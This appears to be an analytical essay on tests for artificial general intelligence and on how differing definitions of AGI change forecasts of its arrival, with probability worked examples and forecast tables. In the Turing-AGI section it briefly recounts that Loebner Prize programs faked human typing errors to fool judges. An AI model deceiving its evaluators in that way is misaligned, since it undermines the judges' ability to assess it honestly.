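ARC-AGI-3 has a clear score because every level has a winning position. Much of the work people associate with general intelligence has no such defined end point. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) mentions an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They reviewed earlier work, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak ideas and made poor use of feedback, and reviewers recommended rejecting the papers.

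No computer could have reached that verdict by checking the papers against a stored answer. Reviewers can disagree, and a paper's importance may become clear only years later. The experiment is still informative because it revealed specific failures. Ignoring a reviewer's correction, for example, is a fault even if no one can score the paper's quality. For open-ended work, several independent judges and a detailed record of what the agent did are probably more useful than a single score.

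ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. This is closer to what many people think current systems lack, but it will be harder to score. If the designers know the right invention beforehand, they are testing whether a system can rediscover it, and otherwise they need another way to tell a good invention from a bad one.

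### Astra and the older tests of AGI

In September 2026, AGI Society compared what was known about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found many gaps in the evidence. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, it found results only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it.

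Some of these tests work poorly for current systems. The Lovelace test made sense when programmers wrote explicit rules and could trace an output back to them. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produced a particular sentence, so the test may now be too easy. A language model without a body will fail Wozniak's coffee test, however much it knows about kitchens.

Astra's results on modern benchmarks are also very uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't share a scale, so averaging them would mean little. They are good evidence that Astra is broadly capable, but they can't settle disagreements about how broad a system's abilities must be to qualify. AGI Society stresses that nobody has directly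 evaluated Astra on other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

### The Turing-AGI test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposed a test based on remote work in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs a job that lasts several days. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled person, gets a computer with a browser and video-call software. For example, a candidate might train as a call-centre worker, then take calls and receive feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

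Ng wants to avoid fixed sets of questions because developers end up adjusting their models to them, at least indirectly. In his test, nobody reveals the job beforehand. He also wants to avoid rewarding deception, which he sees as the main weakness of Turing's version. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's idea, programs benefited from imitating human typing errors.

This is probably the best of the proposals for testing continual learning, because the system has to learn a job and improve with feedback over several days. It would also test causal reasoning if the judge chose suitable work, such as finding out why a website keeps losing customers. It wouldn't test whether the system can set its own goals, because the judge chooses the job.

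Passing a test on one job also doesn't show that a system is general. A system able to do 70% of remote jobs would pass three randomly chosen ones about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Its chance of passing ten would be about 3%. Each job would require skilled people to compare the system against, so the test would be expensive, and different judges might choose jobs of very different difficulty. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so even a long series of passes would be evidence that a system met his definition, but not proof.

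### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks that test breadth more directly, and a system has to succeed at eight of them. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Because the tasks vary, it is hard to pass by engineering a system for one format. Astra's work in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof already gives some evidence on the proof task, for example, but success on one proof doesn't show that a system can convert any proof it is given.

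Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Three of the ten are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven would still have to do one of these three to pass. Passing would be strong evidence of breadth and ability, but most people will never do any of the three, so a system could fail and still have human-level intelligence.

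The three prize-level tasks also depend on judgement. Critics often disagree about which books deserve prizes, and a scientific discovery may take decades to be recognised. None of the ten tasks specifically requires a system to keep what it learns for a long time or to choose a goal for itself, although a major discovery might well involve both.

### Deriving general relativity

*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises Demis Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

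This test is attractive because the system couldn't have read the answer, but physicists know it. They could compare the system's equations with the known ones and check whether the system's equations explain the slight shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory doesn't account for. Hardly any other test of a major discovery would be so easy to mark.

Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult, because one modern footnote in a scanned book could give away part of the answer. The question could give away more if it were worded as "Find a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time", which would leave only the mathematics to do. "Improve our understanding of physics" would be a good test of goal-setting, because the system would have to notice for itself that Newton's gravity conflicts with Einstein's earlier theory of relativity. Even then, Einstein had published some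 of the central ideas by 1911, so a system that used them would start further along than he did.

If the system failed to find the theory, the result would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it, and they were all generally intelligent. Success would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity, but we would still know little about whether the system could learn a new job or follow a film.

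Unsolved problems offer some of the same evidence without a special training run, because a system can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. AI systems have already solved several in mathematics. Faisal reports that, in ARC Prize's view, once people have stated the problem precisely, these proofs use the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. The Einstein Test would provide further evidence if the system also had to find the problem.

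### The Tong Test

The psychologist Yujia Peng, the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu and several colleagues in Beijing proposed the Tong Test in 2023. It places an agent in simulated physical and social surroundings with unlimited possible tasks. The agent should set its own tasks, understand cause and effect, and act on values such as concern for other people. It is the only one of these four proposals that explicitly includes both self-set goals and causal understanding.

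A simulation has an advantage for testing causal understanding because its designers can change one thing, such as the weight of an object or the mood of a character, and calculate what should happen next. They could also bring the agent back after a month to test what it remembered. As with ACED, however, the answers would be correct only in the simulated world.

Self-generated tasks are harder to score. Suppose an agent in a simulated house notices a child reaching for a hot pan and moves the pan away. Most observers would agree that it chose a worthwhile goal, and the simulator could confirm that the child was safe. If the agent spent the afternoon arranging books by colour, it would be unclear whether it was showing curiosity, following a habit from training or wasting time. The designers could write a rule that rewards some choices over others, but an agent trained on that rule would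 again be pursuing the designers' goals.

Requiring a body also makes testing harder. A language model might identify the danger of the pan but be unable to control a simulated arm. Testers could separate its judgement from its coordination by letting it give commands such as "move the pan" instead. This would test a less complete kind of intelligence than Peng and Zhu had in mind, but one closer to the cognitive definitions of AGI that most people now use.

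## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

An AI system that could learn any remote job, as Andrew Ng's test requires, might arrive years before one that could look after a child in a kitchen. A forecast of "AGI" is therefore of little use until we know which kind of system the forecaster means.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Digg reports that on 25 November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis's estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years, and that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

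The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, predicts when AI will reach a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much.

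Two other sources combine the views of many people. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The respondents included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

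| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | A machine can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated AI researchers are worth more to a company than the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A system meets the website's easier criteria | September 2027 (range: September 2026 to November 2029) |
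| Metaculus, general AI | A system meets the harder criteria | November 2030 (range: March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that a system on sale outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 2047 |

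Legg's deadline passes before Hassabis's period begins, but the two forecasts don't contradict each other, because a system could do everything people typically do and still lack abilities only some people have, such as the one Hassabis's Einstein Test measures. Both men are directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI similarly to Hassabis, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg said at the time of the launch that it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved.

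The two Metaculus questions give better evidence that definitions matter, because both appear on the same website and each has about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. Changing the criteria moves the median forecast by more than three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

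The 2050 estimate applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so this person's overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

Respondents were also predicting other people's opinions, since the question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2035 but thought the panel would take five years to accept it should have answered 2040.

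### Ability, deployment and economic effects

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with the ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

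A technology can exist long before it has widespread effects. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software almost instantly. Even so, a superhuman AI researcher could exist in one laboratory well before anyone could buy a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

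This explains only part of the difference between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI very quickly. Other abilities might follow soon after. Someone who expected automated research to speed up progress only slightly could accept their definition and date but still expect accountants and lawyers to keep their jobs for decades.

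### Two wordings about seventy years apart

The best-known example of how wording affects forecasts is a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and published the results in January 2024. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe a less strict version of this term that covers only most professions. In another question, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labour.

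| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines could do every task in a nurse's job, they could presumably do the whole job, so the two dates should be close together.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore parts of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. Respondents may have ignored these instructions, but the survey's wording doesn't support this explanation.

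Respondents considered when machines could do several particular occupations, such as surgery, before they considered all occupations, which may have made them think of harder cases. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility and dealing with other people. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This would shift the forecast of someone who expected a war or a ban on AI, but probably not by 69 years. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

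The method of combining answers also adds uncertainty. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to the task question for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If someone gives a 5% chance within 40 years, the date at which their curve reaches 50% depends heavily on the curve's shape. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

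AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two questions and suggests reporting that the median expert gave a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is fairer than giving either date alone, which would hide the effect of the wording. The analysis also shows how much individual experts disagreed, with about a quarter of them giving a chance of 1% or less by 2048.

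The next round took place in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even this round predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is not a guide to what researchers think now.

### Disagreement about well-defined questions

Better definitions would not make all forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often expect very different things. They cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. There was little doubt about what would count as a solution, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

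Levent Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, notes that the median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had not expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compares many recent forecasts with what happened and finds that most were too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% by September. The main exceptions were leaders of AI companies, whose forecasts were slightly too optimistic.

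These errors are a reason to suspect that the surveys' dates for AGI are also too late, though a stronger reason for some definitions than for others. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may not have underestimated how quickly AI would change the economy.

### Requiring several markers at once

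Suppose someone will call a system AGI only if it has all three markers. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chances of a system having each marker by some future date are 80% for continual learning, 70% for self-set checkable goals and 60% for reliable causal reasoning.

If the three abilities arrive independently, the chance of having all of them by that date is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so a person who thinks each ability is more likely than not might still think AGI unlikely. The chance could be as high as 60% if reliable causal reasoning never came without the other two.

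A definition that requires all three abilities can lead to a much later forecast date than one that requires a single ability. As an illustration, assume that each ability has a 20% chance of arriving in any year until it does, and that the three are independent. The chance of having a particular ability then passes 50% after about three years, while the chance of having all three passes 50% after about seven.

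These markers are unlikely to be completely independent, because more computing power and better training would help with all of them. They also overlap. For example, an agent that can tell which experiment is worth running is using both causal reasoning and judgement about goals. If automated researchers speed up AI development as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, several remaining gaps could close at almost the same time.

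But it isn't plausible that the three will arrive together either. Continual learning may require a reliable way of updating a model's weights, while causal reasoning may improve without one. Developers could also decide for safety reasons not to let systems choose their own goals. And current systems have uneven abilities. Astra, for example, has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but a much lower one on ACED.

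Suppose the three abilities are partly dependent because each is more likely if AI research goes well, which has a 50% chance of happening. Their chances are 95%, 90% and 85% if it does, and 65%, 50% and 35% if it doesn't, so the averages are still 80%, 70% and 60%. If the abilities are independent within each case, the chance of having all three is about 73% when research goes well and 11% when it doesn't, which averages 42%. A figure somewhat above 34% seems more reasonable than one near 60%.

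A less strict rule raises the chance. If any two of the three markers were enough, the chance would be 79% even if the markers were completely independent. Similarly, the Marcus–Brundage rule of eight tasks out of ten makes success much more likely than a rule requiring all ten.

Some real forecasting questions also require several abilities at once. According to Longterm Wiki, the Metaculus criteria for general AI require a single system to pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. No system can qualify until it has all of these abilities, so if robotics is the last to be achieved, the forecast for "general AI" will mainly be a forecast of progress in robotics.

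### Forecasting an ability that has shown no progress

Henning (2025), in *Continual Learning*, doubts that anyone can justify a number like the 80% chance given for continual learning. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in language or reasoning because performance has improved steadily. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Henning concludes that if AGI requires continual learning, no one can confidently predict when it will arrive.

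Henning also thinks that solving memory would not be enough. A home robot has to remember which plants it watered last week, but to learn continually, it would also have to use such experiences to get better at looking after plants.

The argument is convincing against confident dates but not against every forecast. Someone with no trend to extrapolate can still give a range of probabilities. For example, if the chance of a breakthrough is between 10% and 30% a year, the chance within five years is between 41% and 83%. That range is too wide to plan a product around, but it rules out being nearly certain that the breakthrough will or won't happen in that time.

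A system can also improve while its score stays at zero, because a test may give no credit until the system is nearly good enough. A low score may therefore be a poor guide to how long success will take. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026, and one reached 100% in November.

Results from the 2026 learning benchmarks partly address Henning's point. The best system on Continual Learning Bench gained about a quarter of what it could have gained from experience, so a score of zero no longer describes what models can do with their history or notes. But this is only one set of results. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run successive models on the same tasks, preferably with the same harness, and separate what each model learned from what it could already do. Forecasters can now begin to predict scores for learning from notes, but they still have little evidence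 for predicting how well a model that keeps updating its own weights would learn.

Even with a clear trend, a forecaster can't predict when AGI will arrive without knowing what level of capability counts as AGI. Many forecasters track the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

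If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) after 23 months and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) after 37 months. The choice of threshold therefore changes the forecast date by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which horizon would let a leading AI company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

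### Why disagreement grows as the target gets closer

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that disagreement over a definition tends to grow as its target gets closer. The disagreement over AGI therefore doesn't show that the term never meant anything, though some people draw that conclusion.

Adulthood is a useful comparison. A three-year-old isn't an adult, whether adulthood begins at 16, at 18 or with a first job. The definition matters for a 17-year-old. People may then argue a great deal about where adulthood begins, but they don't conclude that there is no such thing as an adult.

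In 2010, it made no practical difference whether a definition of AGI required long-term memory or the ability to choose goals, because no system came close to meeting any common definition. By 2026, some systems met the loosest definitions but not the strictest, so whether AGI existed depended on the definition used.

Irving's point shows that disagreement about AGI doesn't imply the term is meaningless, but it doesn't prove that the term has a clear meaning, because people would also disagree about a meaningless term. If AGI is a real but vague target, disagreement should shrink once systems meet even the strict definitions, just as nobody disputes that a 40-year-old is an adult. If people instead keep adding requirements whenever a system meets the old ones, the term will look much less meaningful.

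### What a forecast has to specify

In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review with predictions for the next 12 months. The last of its nine predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark it. Benaich does mark his own predictions, and he judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He counts every condition in a prediction instead of only the easiest, but "AGI 2027" states no conditions.

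Better forecasters can't solve this problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best people on conventional forecasting questions, but a system still can't predict the answer to a question that has none. He also complains that forecasting websites' rules for settling questions often produce unwelcome surprises. To avoid both problems, a question about AGI should specify at least five things:

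- The boundary of the system, including its harness, its tools and any human help. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses could settle the same question in opposite ways.
- The tasks, or a procedure for choosing them. "All cognitive tasks" leaves people to argue about each failure afterwards.
- The threshold, including which people the system has to match, on what share of the tasks and at what cost.
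- The reliability required, since a system may succeed once in several attempts but not every time.
- The judge, and what happens if the judges disagree or the evidence is incomplete.

The Forecasting Research Institute specifies the kind of work, the threshold, the cost and the judge, but its summary leaves out how consistently the system has to perform. A footnote also describes the target as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are less complete because neither specifies a judge or a fixed set of tasks.

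Forecasters could meet all five requirements by asking whether, by the end of 2029, a single AI system on public sale will do at least 18 of 20 randomly chosen remote jobs as well as the median employee. The system would use a harness fixed beforehand and get no human help. It would do each job in three month-long trials, and would pass only if most of a panel of seven managers, chosen in advance, judged that it did as well as the median employee in all three.

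Each part of this question affects the forecast. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of succeeding in each independent trial. With one trial per job, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least 18 of the 20 jobs. If it had to succeed in all three trials of a job to pass, its chance of passing each job would be 86%, and its chance of passing at least 18 would fall to about 44%.

A question precise enough to settle may no longer be the one people care about. This example leaves out physical work and the ability to choose one's own goals. Sarma and colleagues warn that concrete criteria usually make the target narrower and easier to reach, which probably makes forecasts on websites such as Metaculus earlier than those for broader ideas of AGI. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI. A later forecast was September 2027, which shows that even a narrow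 target can take longer than expected.
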